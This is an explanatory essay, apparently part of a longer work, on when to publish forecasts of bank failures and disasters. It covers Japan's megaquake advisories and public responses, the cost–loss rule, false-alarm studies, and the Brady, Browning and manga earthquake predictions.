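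The main argument against naming banks is that a mistake may be impossible to correct. Unlike a mistaken hurricane warning, which leads to a needless evacuation, a mistaken warning about a sound bank can destroy the bank, and the failure will make the warning look right. Regulators can often do more in private, by ordering a bank to raise money or arranging a sale. If warnings were regular, people would also draw conclusions from their absence. If a central bank named weak banks every March, depositors might treat the others as safe, and a week's delay in publishing the list might start a run.

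The effect of publishing a forecast depends largely on how long people have to respond and what they can usefully do. A warning about a credit boom can come years before a crisis, so banks have time to raise capital and no particular depositor has a reason to withdraw today. Such a warning is more likely to help prevent the crisis than to cause it. If a central bank says that a named bank may fail this month, almost the only useful thing an uninsured depositor can do is withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely.

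The evidence therefore supports publishing probabilities for the whole financial system, and stress-test results for named banks when there is a credible plan to fill any shortfall. It gives much weaker support for announcing that a particular bank is about to fail while regulators can still act. The case for discretion is weaker when regulators aren't acting, which was Schumer's complaint.

### Why a successful warning can look like a false alarm

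*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads a government to take drastic action. The disease then spreads less than forecast, and the forecast looks wrong even if it correctly predicted what would have happened without the action.

Suppose regulators warn about 100 credit booms, each of which has a 40% chance of ending in a crisis if nobody acts. Banks respond to the warnings by raising capital, which prevents half of the 40 expected crises. The other 20 still happen, so 80 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms. In 20 of those 80 cases the warning prevented a crisis, but nobody can tell which 20.

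An economist who later fits a model to these 100 booms will conclude that such booms lead to a crisis only 20% of the time. If regulators then relax because 20% seems tolerable, the risk will return to 40%. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic models in 1976, arguing that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Self-fulfilling forecasts, by contrast, make bad forecasters look good. If a commentator announces a 90% chance that the bank in the first example will fail, the true chance becomes 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 59%. The bank will probably fail, and the commentator will seem to have foreseen the failure, although its chance was only 5% before the announcement.

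Seismologists can avoid much of this problem by testing forecasts of earthquakes rather than deaths, because an evacuation changes the number of deaths but not what seismometers record. Economists have no measure of a banking crisis that is as independent of how people react to a forecast. They can seal their forecasts until afterwards, as the Financial Bubble Experiment did, but this can't show what a public warning would have done.

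To measure the effect of publishing a warning, researchers need similar cases with and without one. If regulators issued a warning whenever business debt had risen by more than 9 percentage points of GDP in three years, researchers could compare countries where it had risen by 9.1 points with those where it had risen by 8.9. The underlying danger would be almost the same, so fewer crises in the first group would suggest that the warnings had prevented some. But Greenwood and colleagues' data include only 50 crises, and very few of the countries would have been that close to the threshold.

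## When a small probability justifies a public warning

Three times between August 2024 and April 2026, Japan's weather agency warned people along hundreds of kilometres of coast of a great earthquake that had about a 1% chance of striking that week. Such a warning can be sensible if people can take an easy precaution that would help them a great deal in an earthquake.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a protective step costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the disaster happened, and that the probability of the disaster is p. Someone who takes the step pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't take it has a probability p of losing L, which is an average loss of pL. Losses that the step can't prevent are the same either way, so they drop out. The step is worth taking if

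C < pL, or p > C ÷ L

The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström described the *cost–loss rule* in the 1920s. Under this rule, a precaution against a disaster with a 1% probability is worth taking if it costs less than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent.

The table applies the rule to three steps, using invented figures and valuing each prevented death at $3 million:

| Step | Cost per person (C) | Fall in the risk of death if the earthquake comes | Loss prevented (L) | Probability needed (C ÷ L) |
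|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplies and the escape route | $10 | 0.1 percentage points | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| Evacuate a whole region for a week | $1,000 | 0.2 points | $6,000 | 17% |
| Evacuate for a week only those who couldn't outrun a tsunami | $1,000 | 30 points | $900,000 | 0.11% |

If the probability of an earthquake is 1%, checking supplies costs $10 and brings an average benefit of $30. Evacuating the whole region costs $1,000 and brings an average benefit of $60, because most residents live where the earthquake is unlikely to kill them. Evacuating only the people a tsunami would catch also costs $1,000, but the average benefit is $9,000.

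This last result depends on how frail those people are. If the chance of an earthquake during the week is 1%, and each person would have a 30% risk of dying in it, their risk of death from the earthquake that week is 0.3%. Moving them does more harm than good if the move kills more than 3 in 1,000, which is a real possibility for frail people. Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that death rates among residents of five nursing homes rose about 2.7-fold after they left the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant.

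In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) compared the costs and benefits of evacuating L'Aquila. They found that the small earthquakes before the disaster had not raised the odds of a large one enough to make a general evacuation worth its cost, and that any measures should focus on the weakest buildings.

In an ordinary week, with a 0.1% chance, none of the three steps passes. The advisory therefore matters only for steps whose C ÷ L lies between 0.1% and 1%. Steps with lasting benefits don't need an advisory. A $50 bracket that stops a wardrobe from falling works for ten years, and at 0.1% a week the chance of the earthquake in that time is about 41%. For people in the path of a tsunami, the average benefit of being elsewhere is $900 in an ordinary week, or about $47,000 a year. An evacuation tower or a house on higher ground would probably help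 them more than advisories would.

The rule compares total costs with total benefits, so it ignores who bears the costs. A warning may cost a hotel the income from its busiest week, while the benefit goes to people elsewhere who are prompted to check their torches. The rule also ignores consent. A household that values its safety more than average may want to leave when the probability of disaster is 1%, while its neighbours may prefer to stay. An advisory lets both choose, but an evacuation order doesn't, so an order needs a better justification than a small average gain.

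Errors in the probability also matter, though perhaps less than people expect. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is 1%, and that is the figure to use for a single decision. The main danger is that the average itself is wrong. The official figure for a Nankai advisory is now about 1%, but in August 2024 it was about 0.4%, according to Ohtani and Hayashi in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*. At 0.4%, checking supplies is only just justified.

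### How Japan's advisories work

The Japan Meteorological Agency runs two systems. The one for the Nankai Trough took its present form in 2019. It starts with an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more in or around the expected rupture zone, or with signs of unusual slow slip on the plate boundary. In the case of an earthquake, the agency announces within 5 to 30 minutes that it is analysing the event. After about two hours it announces one of three results, which the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2025) sets out:

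| Result | Trigger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Megathrust Earthquake Alert | Magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary | Check preparations. Leave for a week if you live where you couldn't escape a tsunami in time |
| Megathrust Earthquake Attention, usually called an advisory | Magnitude 7 to just under 8 on the plate boundary, magnitude 7 or more close to it, or clearly unusual slow slip | Check preparations |
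| Analysis Complete | Anything less | Live normally, but remember that a great earthquake is still possible |

An advisory after an earthquake lasts a week. An alert also lasts a week, and the agency then keeps an advisory in force for another week. The government asks people to move only during an alert, when the chance is about 10% instead of 1%. On the invented figures above, the people most exposed to a tsunami should already move at 1%. The government may be too cautious about asking people to move, or it may be giving more weight to the harm that evacuation does.

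The Nankai Trough has produced great earthquakes in pairs. In 1854 one struck the eastern part, and another struck the western part about 32 hours later. The next pair came in 1944 and 1946. A week-long alert after the first earthquake in each pair would have covered the second one in 1854 but not the one in 1946.

The other system began in December 2022 and covers the trenches off Hokkaido and Sanriku, the Pacific coast of north-eastern Honshu. The government created it because a magnitude-7.2 earthquake had struck two days before the magnitude-9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011. It has only one level, an advisory that the agency issues after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more that could affect the expected rupture zone. According to *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), the advisory applies to 182 municipalities, mostly on the coast between Hokkaido and Chiba, and means the chance of a great earthquake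 in the next week has risen from 0.1% to 1%. The Cabinet Office asks residents to be ready to leave quickly and to carry cash, identity papers and medicines, but not to leave home in advance.

The agency has issued three advisories under the two systems:

- *August 2024, Nankai.* A magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki Prefecture on 8 August, and the advisory ran until the 15th.
- *December 2025, Hokkaido and Sanriku.* A magnitude-7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December. It caused injuries and a tsunami of up to 0.7 metres, according to the Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8, 2025* (2025).
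- *April 2026, Hokkaido and Sanriku.* A magnitude-7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku on 20 April, and the advisory followed that evening.

No great earthquake followed within the week in any of the three cases, but it would take about 300 such weeks without one to show that an estimate of 1% is too high.

Several other earthquakes have come close to the thresholds. In January 2025 the agency announced that it was analysing an event in the Nankai Trough, but it did not issue an advisory. On 25 June 2026 an earthquake off Iwate reached upper 6 on Japan's intensity scale, compared with upper 5 for the one in April. The agency first reported its magnitude as 7.2, but the advisory system uses *moment magnitude*, a slower and more careful measure based on how much the fault slipped. By that measure it was 6.8, so no advisory followed, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について*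 (2026). A fixed threshold makes the system predictable, but the danger doesn't jump from 0.1% to 1% at magnitude 7.0, and residents judge an earthquake by how hard it shakes their house.

On 8 November 2026 an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people. The agency's expert panel found no sign that a great Nankai earthquake had become more likely, according to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*. The panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, made the stronger claim that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake", which nobody can know. But he also said that a great earthquake could still happen and that people should prepare for one.

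### What people did

Surveys found that many people had heard of the first advisory but far fewer had acted on it. The University of Tokyo questioned 9,400 people online between 9 and 11 August 2024, while the advisory was in force. The Japan Times reported that 83% had heard of it, 19.7% had checked their food and water, and 8.1% had made sure their furniture wouldn't fall. Only 2.1% had changed their travel or leisure plans.

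Even a warning of a small probability can ruin a tourist season if the cancellations are concentrated in one place. In Kochi, one of the areas most at risk, at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings for the 9 to 18 August holiday period, although the government had not advised anyone to cancel a trip. A local hotel union representative estimated the loss at about 140 million yen ($948,000), or roughly $100 a guest, according to The Korea Times' *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert*. Shops elsewhere sold out of bottled water.

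Ohtani and Hayashi happened to have surveyed people in the affected prefectures in July 2023, and they asked 2,800 people much the same questions a few days after the advisory ended. In the second survey, 24.7% had done nothing. That figure understates inaction, because watching the news about the advisory counted as doing something. About a quarter had checked their stocks of food or fuel, but only about 5% had secured furniture or slept in a safer part of the house. Both cost little, and the official guidelines recommend steps of this kind.

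Many people also mistook the advisory for a prediction. In 2023, more than 60% thought an advisory would mean at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake within a week. After the quiet week of August 2024, only about 30% said they had thought so when they heard the news. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect the drop reflects hindsight rather than learning, because the respondents already knew that no earthquake had come. In the University of Tokyo's survey, taken during the week itself, three in four people in the affected areas expected an earthquake of some kind.

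Preparations at home had improved since 2023. The share of people with stored drinking water rose from 53% to 65%, and the share with stored food from 42% to 52%. Ohtani and Hayashi still conclude that the advisory had little effect, partly because the Noto earthquake of January 2024 may explain some of the rise. That seems a little harsh, since water to store was one of the things people bought that week, and if even half of the 12-point increase came from the advisory, that was a large effect for a press conference. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the increase the advisory caused.

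The best figures for the later advisories come from Rikuzentakata, a city on the Sanriku coast that lost more than 1,700 people in 2011. The city surveyed residents after the December and April advisories (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*). The share who already knew of the system when the advisory came rose by 18.5 points between the two, to 57.5%. In April, 34% checked their supplies, 30% checked where to evacuate and how to get there, 25% stayed ready to flee, and 31% did nothing in particular. The city opened a shelter for anyone who wanted to leave home, and six people used it on the first night.

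The rise from 24.7% to 31% in the share of people who did nothing is not evidence that people are growing tired of advisories, because the two surveys covered different places and the Rikuzentakata question asked about preparations, so watching television would not have counted. People in Rikuzentakata were also more likely to check their supplies than those in the 2024 surveys. Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025) reports a Cabinet Office official as saying that people nationwide had generally accepted the December advisory calmly, but this was the official's impression the day after the advisory ended, before the office had carried out a survey.

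Most people want the advisories to continue. In Rikuzentakata, 90% thought they were necessary. In Ohtani and Hayashi's survey, 74% wanted the agency to issue the next one, though more than half of that group also wanted a better explanation beforehand. Another 20% wanted advisories only when the odds were higher, and 5% wanted none.

### The argument among Japanese seismologists

Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of Kyoto University's disaster research institute, thinks the probability is too low to justify the disruption. He put it at 0.5% to 0.6% for the week in an interview with The Japan Times, and said people should "stay prepared as though a major event could occur at any time". The cost–loss rule supports much of his argument. Securing furniture and storing water are worth doing in any week, so a warning about a particular week adds little reason to do them.

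Hirata, who defends the system, said the advisory was meant to nudge people to review their preparations. This is a claim about habits rather than probabilities. People put off easy, useful tasks for years, and a named week with a deadline may get them to act. The increase in stored water is some evidence for this. Hirata also compares the advisory to a driver's hazard lights, which warn of congestion ahead without meaning that a crash will follow.

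Takeshi Sagiya, the critic of the headline 30-year probability for Nankai, complained that the whole country seemed to be taking part in a "social experiment" on how people react. Shinichi Sakai of the University of Tokyo partly agreed. He said officials can't run repeated trials of a real advisory, so they have to learn from each one how people understand it and improve the next. Sagiya has a point about consent, since nobody in Kochi agreed to lose a week's bookings. But officials who stay silent also make a choice for the public. If seismologists know the odds have risen tenfold and say nothing, people who would have wanted to move an elderly parent away from the shore lose the chance.

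Hashimoto and Sagiya's strongest objection is that warnings about one region make people elsewhere feel safe. Before 1995 the government concentrated on the Tokai region, and Hashimoto says that people around Kobe came to think an earthquake there was unlikely. No advisory preceded the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026, and most of Japan's dangerous faults lie outside both systems. That is a reason to say so in every advisory, and perhaps to spend more on inland faults, but it doesn't show that people on the Nankai coast would be better off without the information.

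Some of the trouble comes from the name. Ohtani and Hayashi point out that the government introduced the system after concluding that nobody could predict earthquakes reliably, but then named it "Megathrust Earthquake Attention", which sounds like a prediction. They suggest a name that refers to strengthening preparations. The official advice is to carry on as normal while taking care, and they would instead ask people to prepare as much as possible without disrupting daily life.

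### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Yoshio Nakamura, who runs Rikuzentakata's disaster office, expects people to get used to repeated advisories, and says the city is watching whether they make a habit of checking supplies or of doing nothing. People usually call the second outcome the "cry wolf" effect. The best evidence on it comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

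*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different records of false alarms. After adjusting for differences such as each tornado's strength and the time of day, it found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people on average and injured 14% to 32% more. This is good evidence because it measures deaths and injuries instead of opinions, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the comparison missed.

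For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 people who had recently been in an area with a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. But the interviewees had little idea how common false alarms were in their county, so it is hard to see how the false alarms changed their behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found no link between a county's false alarms and what its residents said they did. Together, the three studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than officials tend to fear.

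A tornado warning tells people to take shelter now, so it looks wrong if no tornado comes. An earthquake advisory that gives a 1% chance should be less vulnerable to this problem, because it implies that a quake probably won't happen. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether stating the odds helps in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Their volunteers decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. A computer gave advice, and some groups got more false alarms than others. Very frequent false alarms led to somewhat worse decisions, but telling people the probability of frost had a larger effect, making them more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

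The volunteers played many rounds and saw frost often, so they could learn what the probabilities meant. Nobody gets that practice with great earthquakes. Three in four Japanese expected an earthquake in August 2024, even though the agency and the newspapers had repeatedly explained that the chance was about one in several hundred.

Ohtani and Hayashi's survey also provides some mixed evidence of a cry-wolf effect. They asked what people would do next time at stated probabilities from 0.1% to 80%. Compared with 2023, people were less willing to take almost every step, even at 80%. But more of them intended to check their emergency bags, and at low probabilities the share who would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points. People may instead have learned which steps suit a small probability. The survey also measured intentions, and far more people say they will prepare than actually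 do.

The three advisories may all have been right, so they don't belong in the same count as technical errors, such as the warning the agency sent on 16 October 2026. Its early-warning system, which reacts to earthquakes already under way, misread a deep magnitude-6.9 earthquake near Kamchatka in Russia as a magnitude 9.9 and warned a region from northern to central Japan of shaking up to intensity 7. The strongest shaking anywhere in Japan was intensity 1, and the agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes and apologised, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

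### Guadeloupe and Armero

Two volcanoes show how much harm the two kinds of error can do. In July 1976 La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began throwing out steam and ash after a year of small earthquakes. Everyone involved knew that Mont Pelée, on neighbouring Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people within minutes in 1902. One team reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant magma was rising. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff disagreed and said publicly that the town below was in no danger. Claude Allègre, who ran the institute responsible for monitoring the volcano, thought the danger too great to ignore. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 73,000 people to leave, and most stayed away for more than three months.

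The explosions continued into 1977, but magma never reached the surface and nobody died. Other scientists later rejected the identification of fresh glass. The evacuation badly damaged the local economy, and Tazieff seemed to have won the argument.

But the outcome doesn't settle whether the order was right. At the invented prices used earlier, 15 weeks away costs $15,000 a person. If a major eruption would have killed half of those who stayed, leaving was worth it as long as the probability of one was above 1%. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the evidence available at the time, with its uncertainties, and concluded that it supported the decision to evacuate. Tazieff was right that no great eruption was coming, but it is much less clear that anyone could have been 99% sure of that in August 1976.

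Nine years later, officials in Colombia made the opposite choice. The volcano Nevado del Ruiz had shown signs of unrest since late 1984, and in September 1985 a small eruption sent a mudflow 27 km down one of its valleys. A hazard map finished in October showed the town of Armero, which had about 29,000 people, in the path of future mudflows. The town stood on deposits from an 1845 mudflow that had killed about 1,000 people. Some officials and politicians called the scientists alarmist.

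Nevado del Ruiz erupted shortly after 9 p.m. on 13 November 1985. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the ice cap, and the mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later. More than 20,000 people died there. In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990), Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had put off acting until the last possible minute because they did not want to pay for an early evacuation or a false alarm. He did not blame bad luck or a lack of scientific knowledge.

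The authorities had some reason to hesitate in October, since nobody knew whether the eruption would come in days or years, and emptying a town for years is very expensive. By the evening of 13 November the choice was much easier. If one night on higher ground cost $100 a person, and a mudflow would kill 70% of those who stayed, leaving was worthwhile at any probability of a mudflow above about 1 in 20,000. Even without a forecast of the eruption, lookouts with radios in the upper valleys could have reported the mudflow as it passed, in time for most residents to walk to safety.

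## Publishing disaster forecasts that the evidence does not support

Japan's earthquake advisories give a probability of about 1%, based on worldwide earthquake records. In 1990 Iben Browning, an American business consultant, announced without good evidence that there was a 50% chance of a large earthquake around Missouri on a particular day, and schools in five states closed. If scientists and officials say nothing about such a forecast, people are left with rumours, but discussing it can spread it further.

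### The Peruvian prediction of 1981

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which rock in a deep mine suddenly shatters. He believed that patterns of tiny cracks preceded rock bursts, and that earthquakes were the same process on a larger scale and had similar warning signs. After a magnitude-8.1 earthquake near Lima in October 1974, the aftershocks died down abruptly, and Brady concluded that a much larger earthquake was coming. William Spence, a USGS geophysicist, supplied data and supported him.

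Hough (2010), in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, traces how the prediction changed:

| Date of Brady's statement | What Brady predicted |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude 9.2 in late October or November 1981 |
| April 1981 | Magnitude 8.2–8.4 on 28 June 1981, then one above 9 |
| Late June 1981 | First earthquake postponed to 10 July |

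News of the prediction leaked after Alberto Giesecke, the head of Peru's geophysical institute, briefed government agencies in November 1979. Officials then kept silent to avoid unrest. The philosophers Sol and Turan argue in *The Ethics of Earthquake Prediction* (2004) that the silence made things worse. Peru was preparing for an election after 12 years of military rule, and journalists suspected the government might use the prediction to stay in power. In February 1980 the press learned that the Peruvian Red Cross had asked the United States for 100,000 body bags.

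The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a panel of scientists that advises the USGS, examined the prediction in January 1981. The panel couldn't follow Brady's discussion of "cosmological horizons" and Einstein's equations. His prediction also didn't fit the one simple equation he produced, in which larger earthquakes have longer warning periods. He had identified a warning period of about eight years before a moderate Californian earthquake in 1971, but he was predicting a far larger one off Peru after only seven. The council found nothing in his data or theory to support the prediction.

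That didn't calm people in Lima. When John Filson of the USGS flew there in late June to reassure them, his hotel had about a third of its usual bookings, property prices had fallen sharply, and many people who could afford to leave had gone away for the weekend. No great earthquake came on 28 June, and Brady withdrew the prediction in July. Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found that anxiety was widespread but people changed their behaviour only modestly. Companies bought more insurance, but only temporarily.

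Filson worried that Brady would keep moving the date until he "eventually" predicted an earthquake correctly. Large earthquakes are common off Peru, so anyone who keeps replacing failed dates with new ones will be right in the end.

### Browning's prediction for New Madrid

Browning had a doctorate in zoology and sold a business newsletter. He said the pull of the Moon and Sun would peak around 3 December 1990 and could trigger an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 in the New Madrid zone. This zone, in the central Mississippi valley, had three very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12.

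William Spence, who had withdrawn his support for Brady in 1981, later led the USGS study *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), which shows how weak the evidence for the prediction was. The tidal force Browning cited would be only 0.6% stronger than at a peak in December 1982 and slightly weaker than at one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had occurred on either date. The ordinary chance of a magnitude-7 earthquake in the zone was about 1 in 60,000 for any two days, so Browning was claiming that the probability would be thousands of times higher than usual.

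Many people trusted Browning because he said he had predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake in California ten days before it struck in October 1989. A recording showed that he had only said there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time, and about two such earthquakes happen in an average week.

NEPEC was slow to point this out. Since 1977 it had received about 300 predictions and dismissed most of them without a full investigation, and at first it did the same with Browning's. Emergency officials asked for an evaluation in May 1990, but the USGS didn't release one until 18 October, although the scientists took less than two weeks to write it. By then David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, had vouched for Browning's record, and a magnitude-4.7 earthquake had shaken the region. Three days after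 the evaluation's release, newspapers revealed that Stewart had also backed a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s.

Spence and colleagues list some of the effects:

- School closures caused up to 40,000 absences on 3 December in Missouri alone. Schools also closed in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana and Tennessee.
- Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance. One insurer, State Farm, received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards.
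- The Peabody Hotel in Memphis, usually full over the holidays, was about 15% full.

Many schools closed because their state funding depended on attendance and they expected parents to keep children at home. Each closure made the prediction look more credible to other parents, and the pace of closures kept increasing even after NEPEC rejected the prediction.

No earthquake of magnitude 6 struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. The average for a period that long is about five.

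### A comic book and Japan's tourists

The most recent of the three cases involved a manga, Ryo Tatsuki's *The Future I Saw*, which was first published in 1999 and is based on the artist's dreams. Its cover mentioned a great disaster in March 2011, the month of the Tohoku earthquake, and the book became famous afterwards. A new edition in 2021 predicted another disaster for July 2025, which many readers took to mean 5 July. The 2011 match is weak evidence of foresight, because readers picked out this book only after the earthquake.

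The rumour spread quickly in Hong Kong. Japan was having a record year for tourism, but arrivals from Hong Kong were 11% lower in May 2025 than a year before, according to Interaksyon's *Manga doomsday prediction spooks tourists to Japan* (2025). Business Standard's *Here's why a Manga prediction crashed Japan's tourist numbers in June* (2025) reports that growth in arrivals from all countries fell from an average of 24% in January to May to 7.6% in June, and growth in arrivals from Taiwan fell from 15.5% in May to 1.8% in June. The rumour may not explain the whole slowdown, but Hong Kong tour operators blamed it for their losses, and one told Reuters that its Japanese business had halved (*Viral comic book's doomsday prediction hits Japan's tourism boom*, 2025).

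Nobuhide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, projected that Japan could lose 560 billion yen ($3.9 billion) in tourism revenue. Some of the damage continued after the predicted date because airlines had cut routes. Greater Bay Airlines decided on 2 July to suspend its flights from Hong Kong to the small cities of Yonago and Tokushima from September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Earthquake Panic Sparked by Manga Leads to Sharp Drop in Tourism*. In late August, SoraNews24's *Airport in Japan still reporting loss of tourists after manga's disaster prediction* (2025) reported that losses were continuing and were worst in rural areas.

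The predicted disaster did not happen on 5 July. On 30 July, a magnitude-8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in Russia caused a tsunami that reached Japan but did little damage there. Some people online still claimed that the prediction had come true, which is easier to argue if it was for July in general rather than the 5th.

### Is it wrong to make use of the fear?

Clarence Allen, who chaired NEPEC during the Peruvian affair, had argued in 1976 that scientists should discuss earthquake predictions openly. He expected the public to demand accurate information, which would discourage unfounded claims. Sol and Turan reply with the philosopher Michael Dummett's point that in science it matters little if most people are wrong for a while, as long as they eventually accept the truth. But a false belief about next week's earthquake does harm before it can be corrected.

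Sol and Turan criticise the Peruvian authorities for keeping quiet after the leak, since the public had a right to know how unreliable the prediction was. They think scientists have a duty to inform people and a duty not to disturb them needlessly. Once a prediction is public, giving an honest account of the evidence probably fulfils both duties.

They are more critical of people who found the fear useful. Giesecke tried to use the prediction to win funds for his institute. In 1990 the director of public safety in Sikeston, Missouri, said that even if Browning was wrong, "he's doing a great service for emergency preparedness". Sol and Turan make two arguments against this attitude:

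- *Consequences.* A good aim doesn't justify every means. The expected benefit has to outweigh the harm done by the means, and the calculation has to include side effects and later consequences. In these cases, those include lost business, frightened children and less trust in the next warning.
- *Rights.* Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to an end. An official who lets a family believe a false prediction so that they will store water is taking a decision away from them, even if the water later saves their lives.

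The first argument depends on how large the benefits and harms are. The second applies regardless of their size, but it mainly rules out deception, and officials can use public attention without deceiving anyone. For example, in September 1990 the Arkansas education department told schools there was no reason to expect the tides to trigger an earthquake on 3 December, but still recommended that schools near the fault develop safety programmes, according to Education Week (1990). It also warned schools not to become complacent just because Browning was wrong. Sol and Turan's claim that officials shouldn't see such fear as an opportunity at all goes further than their arguments require.

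Sol and Turan make a similar charge about Parkfield, the Californian town where seismologists waited for an earthquake that came 11 years late. The state's emergency office sent about 122,000 households a brochure explaining that a short-term prediction means an earthquake has become more likely but is not certain. The brochure didn't mention that nobody had yet made a successful short-term prediction from precursors, or that many scientists doubted anyone could. Sol and Turan suspect that officials feared people would ignore warnings if they knew this.

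The omission was wrong, and one more sentence would have corrected it. But it was less serious than exploiting Browning's prediction, because NEPEC had approved the Parkfield prediction and the scientists involved believed in it. Also, four of the seven sceptical papers Sol and Turan cite on this point date from 1997, years after the brochure.

### Did the fear lead to lasting preparation?

Browning's defenders say he did more for preparedness than a dozen community seminars, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Iben Browning will not soon be forgotten here*. If so, the consequences might count in his favour.

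*Quake, rattle and roll* (Southeast Missourian, 1998) gives some results from four telephone surveys that the sociologist John Farley carried out in St. Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston between October 1990 and May 1993. In October 1990, 51% of respondents thought an earthquake was very likely within 10 to 15 years. By February 1991, two months after the forecast date passed without a major earthquake, the figure had fallen to 34.6%. By May 1993, fewer than 11% of people in St. Louis were very concerned about the risk, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and 25% in Sikeston. A county emergency official said in 1998 that many residents had let their earthquake supplies deteriorate.

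Farley's first survey came only weeks before the predicted date, so concern may simply have returned to its earlier level. The surveys don't show that Browning did lasting harm, but they give little support to the claim that he made households better prepared for long.

Institutions did better. By 1998 new schools had to meet earthquake standards, schools in high-risk areas had to hold drills, and officials said that local governments were better prepared. Such changes last after the fear has faded. But it is hard to know how much credit Browning deserves, because the Loma Prieta earthquake had already sped up planning in the Midwest, and Memphis and St. Louis were already debating earthquake rules for buildings. Someone defending Browning on these grounds would also have to show that an honest campaign couldn't have achieved the same.

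Many residents doubted the prediction but took precautions "just in case", which is harder to criticise. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that Browning's method worked, the chance of the earthquake would be at least 0.5%, which is enough to justify checking supplies at the invented prices used earlier for Japan. That reasoning is sound, but 1% is far too high, because tides nearly as strong had come many times between 1988 and 1990 without such an earthquake. If the chance that the method worked was 1 in 10,000, the prediction added only 0.005 percentage points to the chance of an earthquake. Most residents couldn't have worked this out without help from seismologists, so the seismologists' slowness did harm.

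### Review, rebuttal and sealed forecasts

Expert review before release might have stopped Brady, who never published the full theory behind his prediction. In 1983 the Seismological Society of America issued guidelines requiring earthquake predictions to specify a time, place, magnitude and probability. But Sol and Turan point out that codes of practice bind only professionals. Browning wasn't a seismologist, and he called his statements "projections".

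An official council can judge anyone's prediction, but NEPEC's verdicts came too late. Rumours had circulated in Peru for more than a year before its hearing. Spence and colleagues recommend promptly evaluating any prediction that is getting growing media coverage, even if it has no scientific merit. This is sensible, because the harm depends on how many people believe the prediction, whatever its merit.

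Public rebuttal also carries some risk. A scientist quoted in NBR's *Learning from America's Ken Ring moment* says colleagues often hope a bad prediction will go away, and fear that responding would give it "a certain amount of credibility". That fear is probably justified for an obscure prediction, but not for one already widely reported.

In 1990 many scientists said that nobody could predict earthquakes but that a damaging one was always possible. People could take this to mean that Browning might be right. A clearer statement would have given the odds of an earthquake and said that they were no higher on 3 December than on any other day.

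There is little evidence on how well rebuttals work. Spence and colleagues had what they call a subjective impression that people were calmer around Memphis, where the university included a rebuttal with all its preparedness leaflets. One of them ran the university's earthquake centre. Memphis still had cancelled concerts and nearly empty hotels. In June 2025 the head of Japan's weather agency said publicly that nobody could predict the date of an earthquake, and many tourists still stayed away.

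Sealed publication, which Didier Sornette's group used for its market forecasts, avoids frightening people but also leaves them without a warning. That loss is small if the method has no record of success, but it grows with each successful forecast, so the case for secrecy weakens.

### Minority views and a fair rule

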